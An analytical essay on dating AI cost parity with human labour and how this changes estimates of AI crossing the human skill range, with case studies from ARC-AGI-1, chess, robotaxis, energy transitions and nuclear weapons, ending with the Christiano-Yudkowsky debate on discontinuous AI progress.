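Much of the difference arises because the index covers the whole market, including many models that no cost-conscious buyer would choose, whereas a parity date depends on the cheapest system that can do the work. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability, the 75th percentile for January 2025. That price fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year, faster than the index but much slower than Epoch's figure.

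The price per token can also hide savings for the buyer. In Epoch's FrontierMath comparison, GPT-5.2's tokens cost almost three times as much as o4-mini's, but the result cost a third as much because GPT-5.2 used far fewer. The cost of a completed task is therefore the better measure for a parity date.

On that measure, Zhu could not determine whether quality-adjusted prices had fallen. His source had counted each model's tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and he had to apply those counts to earlier months. The data also covered 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier. He concludes that he cannot use them to test Epoch's result.

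Zhu's study gives a reason to distrust fast declines on benchmarks. Six of the nine benchmarks he could test showed a pattern consistent with models having seen the questions in training. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of models but cut the yearly fall in his main index from 40% to about 29%. When he treated the capability scores as exact, leaving them out cut the fall from about 59% to 32%.

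The same problem could affect the other estimates. Epoch concedes that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so a cheap model may be worse at real work than an expensive one with the same score. It adds that models below some size may be too small for general work as agents, regardless of training. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports that Epoch repeated the warning with its September study, acknowledging that laboratories can tune models to particular tests.

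Before naming a parity date, an analyst should test the cheap model on new tasks that resemble the actual job. If it does worse on them than the system that first demonstrated the capability, its price is for a lower level of skill, and the lag is longer than the benchmark suggests.

Prices also fall in steps. Half of the decline in Zhu's main index came in February and September 2025, mostly because cheaper models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano joined the comparison in those months. He found no clear fall from January to July 2026. Parity will usually arrive on the day somebody releases a cheaper model or cuts a price, which may be months before or after the date the formula gives.

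### ARC-AGI-1, from first demonstration to parity

ARC-AGI-1 is a useful check on the formula because ARC Prize recorded a human price and estimated the cost of the first AI success. In December 2024 o3-preview scored 87.5% on the puzzles, which people did for about $5 a puzzle. OpenAI never published the cost of the AI run. Sherwood News reported that ARC Prize first estimated it at about $3,400 a puzzle, and that in 2025 the foundation came to think o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, was a better guide to the cost. ARC Prize revised the figure again in December 2025, using the price of o3-pro.

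| Basis of the estimate | Cost per puzzle | Cost ratio | Lag at d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $3,400 | 680 | 2.8 years |
| o1-pro prices | Up to $30,000 | Up to 6,000 | 3.8 years |
| o3-pro prices | $4,560 | 912 | 3.0 years |

The highest estimate is almost nine times the lowest, but the forecasts differ by only a year. All of them put parity in late 2027 or 2028.

Parity came much sooner. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, its claim of a 390-fold saving implied a price of about $11.70 a puzzle, a little over twice the human price. By July 2026 ARC Prize had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a puzzle. The parity lag at the 87.5% level was therefore at most 19 months. Even if parity came at the end of that period, the price fell at an annual rate of at least 74-fold, far above the averages in the studies.

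One likely reason is that the first run was so wasteful, using about 172 times as much computing as the run that scored 75.7%. When a laboratory sets a record this way, a slightly better model can reach the same score at a much lower cost. A record that depends on a large model's knowledge may not become cheaper to match so quickly.

ARC-AGI-1 is also a famous benchmark that developers had good reason to work on. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The short lag may partly reflect skill at this kind of puzzle, so it is risky to assume the same rate for a job like bookkeeping.

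At a lower level of skill there may have been no lag, because the ensemble of contest entries that scored 81% could already have been as cheap as a person. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* now lists a computing limit of $50 for contest entries to solve 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents per puzzle. If the earlier entries cost the same, an ensemble of up to 12 would have cost no more than a person.

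Model choice made an even bigger difference at lower scores. The Decoder reported in 2025 that o4-mini scored 21% for about five cents a puzzle, while o1-pro cost about $11 a puzzle for a similar score. An analyst tracking only o1-pro would have overstated the price of that performance by a factor of about 220.

The leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so it omits the 87.5% run, which cost $456,000. Anyone who took the first demonstration from that list would date it to a later, cheaper system and underestimate the lag. A sound entry for this level would read "first demonstration December 2024, parity by July 2026, lag at most 19 months," with the revised cost of $4,560 beside it.

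## Recomputing how fast AI crosses the human skill range

Dating by cost parity changes the crossing time only if the parity lag differs between the bottom and the top of the human skill range. To recompute a published crossing time, an analyst needs both lags and must know whether the date at each end marks a first demonstration or cost parity. AI Impacts published the best-known crossing times, for five domains, in October 2020.

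### How AI Impacts dated each crossing

| Domain | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, Bernstein's program | 2006, Rybka 1.2 | About 49 years |
| English draughts | About 1956, Samuel's program | 1994, Chinook | About 38 years |
| Go | Before 1987, several programs | 2017, AlphaGo | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998, early bots | 2018, AlphaStar | About 20 years, to high professional level |
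| ImageNet | 2012, AlexNet | 2015, ResNet | 3 years, from untrained to trained human |

The evidence is generally better for the top of each range than for the bottom. In chess, Elo ratings predict results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score just under 76% of the points, according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes 800 as a beginner's rating and gets the 1957 date from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source for it. At the top, Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list in 2006, when the best human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851.

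AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated his program on television. Nobody knows exactly how well the program played, and starting in 1961 instead would cut the crossing time to 33 years. In 1994 Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and became champion when he withdrew because of illness, though it had never beaten him in a match.

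AI Impacts relied on informed guesses from a programmer and a Go wiki to conclude that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. Three games were too few to prove that it was stronger than him, but a version from that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100.

The start date for StarCraft is the least certain. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, bases it on private discussions with people who write StarCraft bots, who thought a bot could have beaten a new player as soon as the game came out. In 2018, AlphaStar beat a strong professional, apparently 13th in that year's championship standings, so this crossing does not extend to the best human player. Its length also depends on whether the machine is allowed to issue commands faster than a person can.

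AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) measured untrained human performance by asking five people to classify images. Their median error rate was 19%, compared with 15.3% for AlexNet. For trained performance, AI Impacts used the better of two expert annotators, who had an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 4.5% for ResNet.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that took up AI Impacts' question, uses different endpoints for ImageNet. It sets beginner level at about twice the human error rate and superhuman level at half of it. By these definitions, AI reached beginner level in 2013 and superhuman level in 2017, so the crossing took four years. The project also treats the 5.1% error rate as average human performance, whereas AI Impacts treats it as trained performance. If the crossing ends at that rate instead of at superhuman level,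 it took two years.

The same project shows a larger effect in limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker. The project's range is 18 years, from Loki, a better-than-average program in 1997, to Cepheus, a 2015 program that no opponent could beat in the long run. But Polaris, a 2007 program, had already beaten a team of six professionals, so an analyst measuring only the time to reach professional level would report about ten years.

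AI Impacts set the endpoints of its five crossing times by how well a system performed, with no condition on price, so most of the dates are first-demonstration dates. Chess is a partial exception, because the Swedish association happened to test programs on ordinary computers.

### How the two lags change the crossing time

Let D₁ and D₂ be the first-demonstration dates at the bottom and top of the range, and L₁ and L₂ the parity lags at those levels. The parity dates are D₁ + L₁ and D₂ + L₂. Subtracting one from the other gives

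crossing time by parity = (D₂ − D₁) + (L₂ − L₁).

The first bracket is the crossing time measured by first demonstration. The crossing time measured by cost parity equals that time plus the lag at the top of the human range minus the lag at the bottom, so the two crossing times are the same when the lags are equal.

Suppose the price of any fixed level of skill falls tenfold a year. The first system at beginner level appears in year 0 and costs 10 times as much as a human beginner, so AI at that level reaches cost parity one year later, in year 1. The first system at expert level appears in year 6 and costs 1,000 times as much as a human expert, so AI at that level reaches parity three years later, in year 9.

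| Date used at the bottom | Date used at the top | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, year 0 | Demonstration, year 6 | 6 years |
| Parity, year 1 | Parity, year 9 | 8 years |
| Demonstration, year 0 | Parity, year 9 | 9 years |
| Parity, year 1 | Demonstration, year 6 | 5 years |

The last two rows are mistakes because they measure different things at the two ends of the range. An analyst can easily make them by taking dates from separate histories, one about laboratory records and the other about products. Using first demonstration at the bottom and cost parity at the top always makes the crossing look too slow. The result is longer than the parity figure by the full lag between demonstration and parity at the bottom.

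Swapping the cost ratios reverses the effect. If the beginner-level system costs 1,000 times the human price and the expert-level system costs 10 times, they reach parity in years 3 and 7, so the crossing takes four years. This is plausible if a laboratory spends heavily to get a new method working and has made it much cheaper by the time it reaches expert level.

When prices fall at the same rate d at both levels, the lag formula gives

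L₂ − L₁ = log(R₂/R₁)/log(d),

where R₁ and R₂ are the cost ratios at the bottom and top. Only the ratio between them matters, so an analyst who overestimates both AI systems' costs by the same factor will still get the right crossing time. An error in d does more damage. In the example, R₂ is 100 times R₁, and the parity crossing time rises from 8 years to 8.9 if prices fall fivefold a year and to 10.2 if they fall threefold.

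This shortcut fails if a system is already cheaper than a human when it first appears, because its lag is then zero rather than negative. It also fails if prices fall at different rates at the top and bottom of the human range. If systems at both levels start at 100 times the human price, Gundlach and colleagues' extreme estimates for science questions imply a lag of 1.3 years at the top and 8.7 years at the bottom, which would shorten the crossing time by more than seven years.

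The correction matters more when the crossing is short. Two extra years would hardly matter for draughts, where the start is uncertain by more than that, but they would turn ImageNet's three years into five. The lags for ImageNet were probably close to zero, however, since a trained network can label an image in a fraction of a second and a person has to look through a long list of categories.

### Why expert wages matter

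Experts usually charge more than beginners, so a machine at the top of the skill range can cost more and still match the human price. Multiplying an expert's fee by k shortens the lag at the top by log(k)/log(d) years, but not below zero.

In the example, let a human beginner charge $20 for a task. The first beginner-level machine then costs $200. Let the first expert-level machine cost $200,000, and keep the tenfold yearly fall in price. The crossing time now depends on what the human expert charges:

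| Expert's fee | Cost ratio at the top | Lag at the top | Crossing time by parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 10,000 | 4 years | 9 years |
| $200 | 1,000 | 3 years | 8 years |
| $2,000 | 100 | 2 years | 7 years |
| $20,000 | 10 | 1 year | 6 years |

The fee rises tenfold from each row to the next, and the crossing gets a year shorter. If prices fell only threefold a year, the crossing would get 2.1 years shorter with each row.

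AI's crossing from beginner to expert level takes longer when dated by cost parity than by first demonstration if the cost of the first capable machine rises by a larger factor between those levels than the human fee does. It takes less time if the human fee rises by the larger factor.

The crossing time can even be negative. Suppose one system is the first to reach both levels, costs $100 per task at either, and nothing cheaper can do the beginner's work. It immediately undercuts an expert who charges $200, but a beginner who charges $20 stays cheaper for another eight months. AI would then be worth hiring as an expert before it was worth hiring as a beginner. This cannot happen if the two humans charge the same, because a machine that does expert work at that price can do the easier work too.

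The fee has to be for skill alone, because a celebrated surgeon or chess champion can charge partly for fame, which a machine of equal skill does not supply.

### Chess on supercomputers, PCs and phones

AI Impacts has used two dates for the top of the human range in chess. Its page on crossing times uses 2006, while its *Historic trends in chess AI* says that chess AI became superhuman in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, in a six-game match. On the crossing-times page, AI Impacts rejects 1997 because winning one match does not prove that a machine deserves a higher rating than its opponent. With a start in 1957, the crossing takes 40 years if it ends in 1997 and 49 if it ends in 2006.

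The machines also belonged to different price classes. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes Deep Blue as a supercomputer of 30 linked processors with 480 special-purpose chess chips, when a common desktop had a single 300 MHz processor. Until 2008 the Swedish association tested programs on a PC with a 1.2 GHz processor and 256 MB of memory. Rybka's 2006 rating therefore reflects its strength on an ordinary home computer. The rating comes from games against other programs, so the comparison with Kasparov assumes that the Swedish and human rating scales match.

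The 49-year figure therefore runs from an expensive machine at the bottom of the human range in 1957, when no cheap computers existed, to a cheap one at the top in 2006. The nine-year figure in the invented example is the same kind of mixture, although AI Impacts chose 2006 because of the ratings, not the price of the hardware.

A consistent figure for cheap computers needs the date when a home computer first played as well as a human beginner. It must lie after 1957, and probably before 1984, when the Swedish data begin. Taking 1980 as a guess:

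| Machines compared | Bottom | Top | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First capable machine at both ends | 1957 | 1997 | 40 years |
| First capable machine, then a PC | 1957 | 2006 | 49 years |
| PC at both ends | About 1980 | 2006 | About 26 years |

On that guess, cheap computers reached the bottom of the range 23 years after the first capable machine and the top only nine years after, so they crossed it in 26 years (40 + 9 − 23). Record-setting machines took 40 years; cheap ones crossed faster because they started so far behind. If cheap computers actually reached the bottom in 1984, their crossing took 22 years.

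Judging by other events, champion-level play reached cheap hardware slightly earlier or later than 2006. In July 2005 the program Shredder 9.0 won a regular tournament in Argentina on standard hardware. ChessBase's *Shredder 9.0 wins the Copa Mercosur* (2005) said that such a program would now win any regular tournament. ChessBase sells chess software, and a tournament win is weaker evidence than a rating from thousands of games.

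Handheld devices followed in 2009. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) reports that Pocket Fritz 4 scored 9.5 out of 10 on a pocket computer, a performance rating of 2938. That is higher than Kasparov's best rating, but the opposition was modest. One of the stronger opponents was a grandmaster rated 2522, and the crosstable in HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009* includes several players rated around 2400 or below. The performance rating is also very sensitive to single games at such a high score. By the Elo formula that Regan gives, one more draw in place of a win would have lowered it by about 130 points, to roughly 2808. The result supports a claim of grandmaster strength, but it does not prove that the device could have beaten a world champion. HIARCS, which made the program's chess engine, said this was the third time it had reached grandmaster strength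 on a handheld.

These are dates for cheap hardware, not for cost parity, because human chess play has no clear price. Nobody pays a beginner to play. A world champion's fee for a public match might be so large that a rented supercomputer would cost no more, in which case the lag at champion level was close to zero. But a strong sparring partner charges far less than a supercomputer would have cost.

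By 2009 the choice of wage hardly mattered. Pocket Fritz 3, the previous version, sold for €49.99, which is 10 cents an hour over 500 hours of play, plus the cost of the device. A sensible entry for chess would therefore date champion strength on a home computer to 2006 and leave the parity date unspecified, with a note that parity came by the end of that decade for anyone who would otherwise have paid a strong player.

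Part of the delay after Deep Blue was due to software that had not yet been written. *Measuring hardware overhang* tested Stockfish 8, a much later program, with its computing power reduced to imitate old machines. It reached Kasparov's level on the equivalent of a 1994 desktop processor. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, puts Stockfish 8 at about 3,000 Elo with the computing power of a 1997 desktop. The tests kept memory constant, which probably overstates how well the program would have played on the older machines. They show that a forecast of the lag based on hardware prices alone would have left out an important source of savings, better software. They do not move the parity date to 1994, because nobody had the program then.

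### Driverless taxis

Taxi driving is paid work, so an analyst can at least say that a driverless ride has to match the cost of a ride with a human driver, which includes the car, fuel and insurance as well as the driver's pay.

Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, Waymo, has clearly demonstrated the capability. Banyan Hill's *The Robotaxi Race Just Got Serious*, an investor newsletter from September 2026, reports that Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week but is not yet profitable, although Alphabet does not publish Waymo's results separately. In February, Waymo's co-chief executive said the company was trying to become more cost-effective while expanding its fleet, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

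The best cost figures are for the vehicles. According to Banyan Hill, analysts think some of Waymo's older cars, modified Jaguars, cost well over $100,000 each. The new model, the Ojai, reportedly costs around $38,000 before tariffs and other expenses, and industry estimates put its driving hardware below $20,000. None of these figures comes from Waymo. Banyan Hill warns that a popular claim of a fall from $100,000 to $20,000 compares a whole Jaguar with only the driving hardware on the new car.

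If a car gives 20 rides a day for five years, or 36,500 in total, a $100,000 car costs $2.74 a ride and a $58,000 car costs $1.59, a saving of $1.15. Other costs include charging, cleaning, repairs, storage and remote staff who help when a car meets something unusual. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether a ride has reached cost parity without knowing these other costs.

Waymo's losses also do not show whether it has reached cost parity, because a company that is developing new technology and opening in new cities can lose money overall even if each additional ride costs less than a human-driven one. A low fare would not prove parity either, because an expanding company may charge less than its costs. S&P Global expects driverless rides to be more than 60% cheaper than rides with a human driver, according to a Quartz article relayed in Money.bg's *Хиляди съкратени на Запад карат за Uber.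 Роботакситата започват да ги притискат*, but this is a forecast. A fair entry as of September 2026 would be "demonstrated, cost parity not established."

The price of human labour may also be changing. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports this complaint from a union that represents Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta. Data from the analytics company Gridwise, which Money.bg also reports, give the complaint some support. In five cities with driverless taxis, drivers made 5.3% fewer trips an hour in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, compared with a 2.6% fall nationally. Gridwise cautions that seasons, local conditions and the platforms' algorithms also affect the figures.

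Drivers' hourly pay fell in Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco because they had fewer trips, even though their revenue per trip rose slightly. Cost parity depends on what the buyer pays for a human-driven ride, which had not yet fallen in those cities.

If it does fall, the effect on the date depends on how quickly the machine gets cheaper. If competition cuts the price of a human-driven ride from $10 to $8 while the cost of a driverless ride is falling 20% a year, parity comes a year later than it would have at the old price. If the cost were falling tenfold a year, as in the earlier examples, the delay would be about five weeks. Cars and cleaning do not get cheaper as fast as computing, so changes in wages affect the date more here than for office work.

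Cost parity still cannot show how long AI takes to cross the human skill range in taxi driving. Passengers pay a superb driver about the same as an ordinary one, so the market has no separate prices for beginner, expert and champion driving. Chess has a well-measured range of skill, but no clear wage to compare with the cost of AI.

### Start and end dates in energy research

Historians of energy technology have had the same trouble with durations. Some describe transitions that took decades or centuries, while others describe quick recent ones. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, argue that the contrast arises because researchers defined and measured the transitions differently.

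*Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) tests how much the choice of start and end dates matters. It covers 16 technologies, from steam engines to mobile phones, and measures each one's formative phase, the early period in which a technology gets ready for mass growth. The phase could start with the first prototype, the first commercial use or the first continuing series of products. The paper considers five kinds of evidence for its end, including the year of the largest fall in cost and the year when 2.5% of potential users had adopted the technology.

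The phase lasted 22 years on average using a single preferred start and end for each technology, but 75 years using the earliest start and latest end found for each.

| Technology | Preferred dates | Earliest start and latest end |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power | 1977 to 1992, 15 years | 1887 to 2002, 115 years |
| Cars | 1888 to 1911, 23 years | 1873 to 1955, 82 years |
| Nuclear power | 1954 to 1967, 13 years | 1951 to 1973, 22 years |

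The dating rule can change which technology looks faster. Wind power developed faster than cars by the preferred dates but more slowly by the widest ones. The widest dates add 100 years to wind power's development, 90 of them from moving the start back to the first prototype. They add 59 years for cars, 44 of them from a later end date. The date AI reached the bottom of the human range can matter as much as the date it reached the top, as it did for chess on home computers. Arguments about AI usually concentrate on the top.

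Counting more of the process also gives a longer duration. According to Resilience, a 2018 study led by Robert Gross of Imperial College London counted from a technology's discovery until it was well established, and found an average of 43 years for nuclear power, gas turbines, solar cells and wind turbines. Bento and Wilson's preferred dates give 13 to 25 years for nuclear, natural gas and wind power.

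The comparison with AI supports the arithmetic but not any particular lag, because Bento and Wilson's preferred end date measures adoption and none of their dates marks when a technology became as cheap as the one it replaced. In their data, the phase lasted an average of 42 years for technologies with a high initial cost and 25 years for those with a low one, but the cost data covered only seven technologies and the difference was not statistically significant.

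Their way of choosing the preferred dates would also work for AI. They wanted indicators that matched the process they were studying, were available for almost every technology, and agreed reasonably well with the alternatives. They then applied the same pair of indicators to every technology they had data for, and published the longest estimate beside the preferred one. *Time to get ready* (Bento, Wilson and Anadon, 2018) later proposed a definition to clarify the phase's scope and duration.

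AI Impacts' five figures do not meet that standard for comparisons with one another. The crossing ends above the best human rating in chess, at a strong professional in StarCraft and at a single practised annotator in ImageNet. To conclude that AI crossed one range faster than another, an analyst would have to choose a top level that exists in every domain, such as a typical full-time professional, and find the demonstration and parity dates for that level.

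## Checking whether a jump in capability is also a jump in cost-effectiveness

A sudden rise in the best AI performance can mean that the technology improved quickly, or that somebody paid far more than usual for one run. An analyst has to measure the jump in both performance at any price and performance per dollar to tell which happened. The largest study of such jumps covers mostly older technologies, from pyramids to missiles, and most of its measures leave out cost.

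### How AI Impacts sizes a jump

A *discontinuity* is a jump in a metric, sized by the years of earlier progress it equals. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last revised substantially in 2020, gives an example. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the invention came 95 years early. In symbols, if a metric that had been rising by r a year goes from x₁ in year t₁ to x₂ in year t₂, then

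size of the jump = (x₂ − x₁)/r − (t₂ − t₁).

For a metric that had been growing by a steady percentage, the same formula works with logarithms.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It calls a jump robust if it judges that the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend. Across 38 trends, it found ten events that caused large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

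These events affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. That figure is at best a loose upper bound for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for cases that seemed abrupt. Its data are also patchy, and it expects many small errors remain.

The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve the analyst expects the trend to follow. The *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts it roughly 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the growth of warships had been accelerating along a curve closer to a hyperbola, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

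AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures jumps in years of previous progress. It excludes metrics that go from zero to a positive number, because any gain equals infinitely many years of progress if there was none before. Many first demonstrations in AI start from zero. The score on FrontierMath Erdős, for example, rose from zero when GPT-6 Astra solved the first conjectures, so an analyst cannot use this measure to determine how abrupt that jump was.

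The choice of metric matters as much as the choice of curve. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. Measured by the speed of sending a 140-character message, it was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend, but a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how close they come to what people want. A *feature*, such as the size of a ship, is desirable but not the main purpose. A *performance proxy*, such as the cotton one person can clean in a day, roughly measures the purpose, and a *value proxy* also accounts for cost. The 16 features of products averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years, while the six performance proxies for products averaged 0.3.

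There were too few value proxies for a similar average, but AI Impacts did look for a jump in cost in these four cases:

| Invention | Jump in output or performance | Jump in cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Whitney's cotton gin | 10 to 25 years, not robust | Unclear, probably not a large one |
| Printing press | Over 100 years in books produced, not robust | Prices fell sharply, but had also done so not long before |
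| Penicillin, for syphilis | None over ten years in deaths or cases | None clear |
| Nuclear weapons | About 7,000 years in energy per kilogram | None clear |

None of the four cases shows a clear jump in cost-effectiveness. This fits the idea that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most, but the cost data are poor for all of them, and a real jump can be hard to see in noisy price data.

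### Nuclear weapons by the kilogram and by the dollar

The *relative effectiveness factor* of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT that would release as much energy as one kilogram of the explosive. Before 1945, the best factor had risen from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons had a factor of around 4,500, an increase of about 11 doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old rate.

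With fuller data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* calculates a jump of about 7,000 years, or over 3,000 if it assumes a different trend. The true jump was a little larger, because AI Impacts counted the weight of the whole nuclear bomb but only the filling of conventional ones. The jump happened because nuclear reactions release far more energy per kilogram than chemical reactions.

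The costs look quite different. AI Impacts gives these estimates in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| First nuclear bombs, marginal cost | $16,800 |
| First nuclear bombs, average cost | $111,000 |
| Planned US weapons, 2013 | $400 |

The marginal cost is about $335 million for a bomb as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT. The average cost is a $20 billion estimate for the whole Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed the bomb, divided by the combined power of the nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests. By the cost ratio used for AI, a nuclear explosion cost 1.6 times as much as the same energy from TNT if development costs are excluded, and nearly 11 times as much if they are included.

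Building more bombs would have brought the cost per ton closer to TNT's, but not down to it. If the $20 billion includes making the first nine bombs, about $17 billion of it was fixed cost. Spread over 100 bombs, that adds $8,500 a ton to the marginal cost, for a total of about $25,000 a ton. The total can't fall below TNT's $10,500 until the marginal cost does, which eventually happened if the very approximate $400 figure is anywhere near right.

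These data are weak. The marginal cost of a nuclear bomb comes from an anecdote: the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that his bomb cost about $25 million. The TNT price comes from a congressional hearing, which AI Impacts treats as evidence for 1920 although the bill was for 1918. It covers only the explosive, whereas the nuclear figure covers a complete bomb. If casings, fuses and assembly added 60% to the price of a conventional bomb, the marginal costs would be equal.

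An earlier post, *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015), compares the $25 million bomb with $21 million of TNT. It gives the bomb's power as 200 kilotons, presumably a mistake for 20, since $21 million at 44 cents a pound buys only about 24,000 tons of TNT.

AI Impacts has no long record of prices for explosives before 1945, so it cannot convert any change in cost into years of progress. The evidence makes a huge gain in cost-effectiveness unlikely, but does not prove that it followed a smooth trend.

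### One aircraft, one city

Energy per dollar may be the wrong measure, because the goal of bombing a city is not to release energy. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also compares the bomb with firebombing by cost per death. He takes a figure of £5,000 per death for firebombing from a thesis, converts it to roughly $10,000, though he is unsure of the conversion, and assumes that a nuclear weapon kills about 100,000 people. Killing that many people by firebombing would have cost about $1 billion.

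The Manhattan Project cost roughly $2 billion in 1940s dollars, or $1 billion for each of the two bombs dropped on Japan. Christiano judges that, even at that cost, the first nuclear weapons were competitive with firebombing, although they cost on average more than ten times as much as TNT per ton of explosive power. By 1950 the United States had over 100 weapons, and each one's share of the development cost was close to its manufacturing cost. He estimates they were by then about ten times cheaper than firebombing.

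A commenter on Christiano's post objected that measuring in dollars and tons of TNT makes conventional and nuclear bombing look interchangeable. Conventional bombing took a campaign to do as much damage as a nuclear attack did in one mission, and a single nuclear bomber that got through could cripple a city. The commenter proposed measuring the time needed per target instead. Grace had made a similar point about cost, that planes and crews appear to be much more expensive than the bombs they carry.

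Which weapon is cheaper depends heavily on the cost of delivery. As a rough calculation, suppose a bomber carries five tons of conventional explosive, so it takes 4,000 flights to match one 20-kiloton bomb. In 2014 dollars, the TNT costs $210 million and the nuclear bomb $335 million, a difference of $125 million, or about $31,000 per flight. If each flight costs more than that in fuel, crew and lost aircraft, the nuclear bomb delivers the same energy for less money. Including development costs raises the break-even to about $500,000 per flight. However, 4,000 separate loads would damage a wider area, because one large explosion wastes energy on ground it has already flattened.

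Counting by aircraft therefore supports the view that 1945 brought a jump in usefulness as well as in energy per kilogram. But to be useful, a weapon also has to reach its target and be available in quantity. Other commenters replied that American bombers of the late 1940s were vulnerable to jet fighters, and that the United States had barely a dozen bombs in 1948, most of them unusable because they hadn't been maintained. In Christiano's summary, nuclear weapons took about four years to make and another four to substantially overtake conventional explosives.

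Software is trivial to copy once written, so one commenter thinks this delay makes the bomb a poor guide to AI. But a shortage of computing power can limit how many copies run, as a shortage of bombs limited the American air force.

### Whether new technologies start out uncompetitive

Grace's 2015 post considers one reason why cost-effectiveness might improve smoothly even when capability jumps. Suppose many possible projects each get a little cheaper every year, and somebody carries out each one as soon as it is worth its price. No project would then be left undone long enough to become a spectacular bargain, so a new technology could bring a sudden jump in capability only if it were also expensive.

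Grace argues that the atomic bomb only appears to fit this theory. A few years earlier, even physicists generally thought such a bomb was impossible, so nobody had considered the project and rejected it as too expensive.

In discussions during 2021, Christiano made a related argument about how one technology replaces another. He argued that a new way of doing a job usually starts out worse than the old one, though he accepted that somebody may discover one that improves much faster. The new way improves until it overtakes the old one, and progress is faster from then on. For example, engineers built many bad cars before they built one that could replace a horse.

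Suppose the old technology gets 2% more cost-effective each year. The new one starts at a tenth of the old one's cost-effectiveness and improves by 20% a year, so it overtakes the old one after about 14 years. At that point the best available cost-effectiveness does not jump, but its annual growth rate rises from 2% to 20%.

AI Impacts' method can still record a discontinuity here if the data are sparse. A 20% gain equals about nine years of progress at 2%, so if the next measurement comes one year after the overtaking, the jump is eight years. If it comes after two years, the jump is 16 years and counts as a moderate discontinuity. Grace found that 14 of 15 trends with a sharp change in growth rate had a discontinuity at the same time as such a change.

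Christiano allows an exception, which he thinks is rare, for very large fixed costs. If developers must spend a significant share of a country's GDP before any version works, and cannot build a cheaper version that costs more to run, nobody will build the poor early versions, and the first one to appear may be far better than anything before it.

He also treats nuclear weapons as a special case, because their designers could not make them cheaper by making them weaker or less reliable. So he does not think the bomb is strong evidence for or against continuity elsewhere.

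Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, answered Christiano in the same year. He agreed that every invention has precursors, but denied that they need to be nearly as useful as the invention itself. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 aircraft, but not ones that flew 80% slower. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but produced no useful power. A smooth change in design can produce an abrupt change in results, because the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 others on average and grows if it leads to 1.001.

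He added that laws and slow institutions may keep precursors off the market even if they work. A laboratory could then have a very powerful prototype although no earlier version had earned much money, and anyone relying on sales or prices would get no warning.

Christiano replied that large jumps mostly happen where few people are trying. He said Go programs improved abruptly when DeepMind put a large team on a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He expects jumps to get rarer as investment in AI grows, because competitors will already have found the easy gains. Yudkowsky thought this argument needed further assumptions, especially that spending a tenth as much would bring a good part of the benefit.

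The historical record gives Christiano some support. On average, large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of total progress in the trends AI Impacts studied, even though it had picked those trends for looking abrupt. Christiano's guess for algorithms is about 10%, counted on a logarithmic scale. But these are averages, and Yudkowsky worries that a single jump, to AI with very general abilities, could end the world. The average for ships and bridges is weak evidence about whether AI has a threshold like the one in a nuclear reactor.

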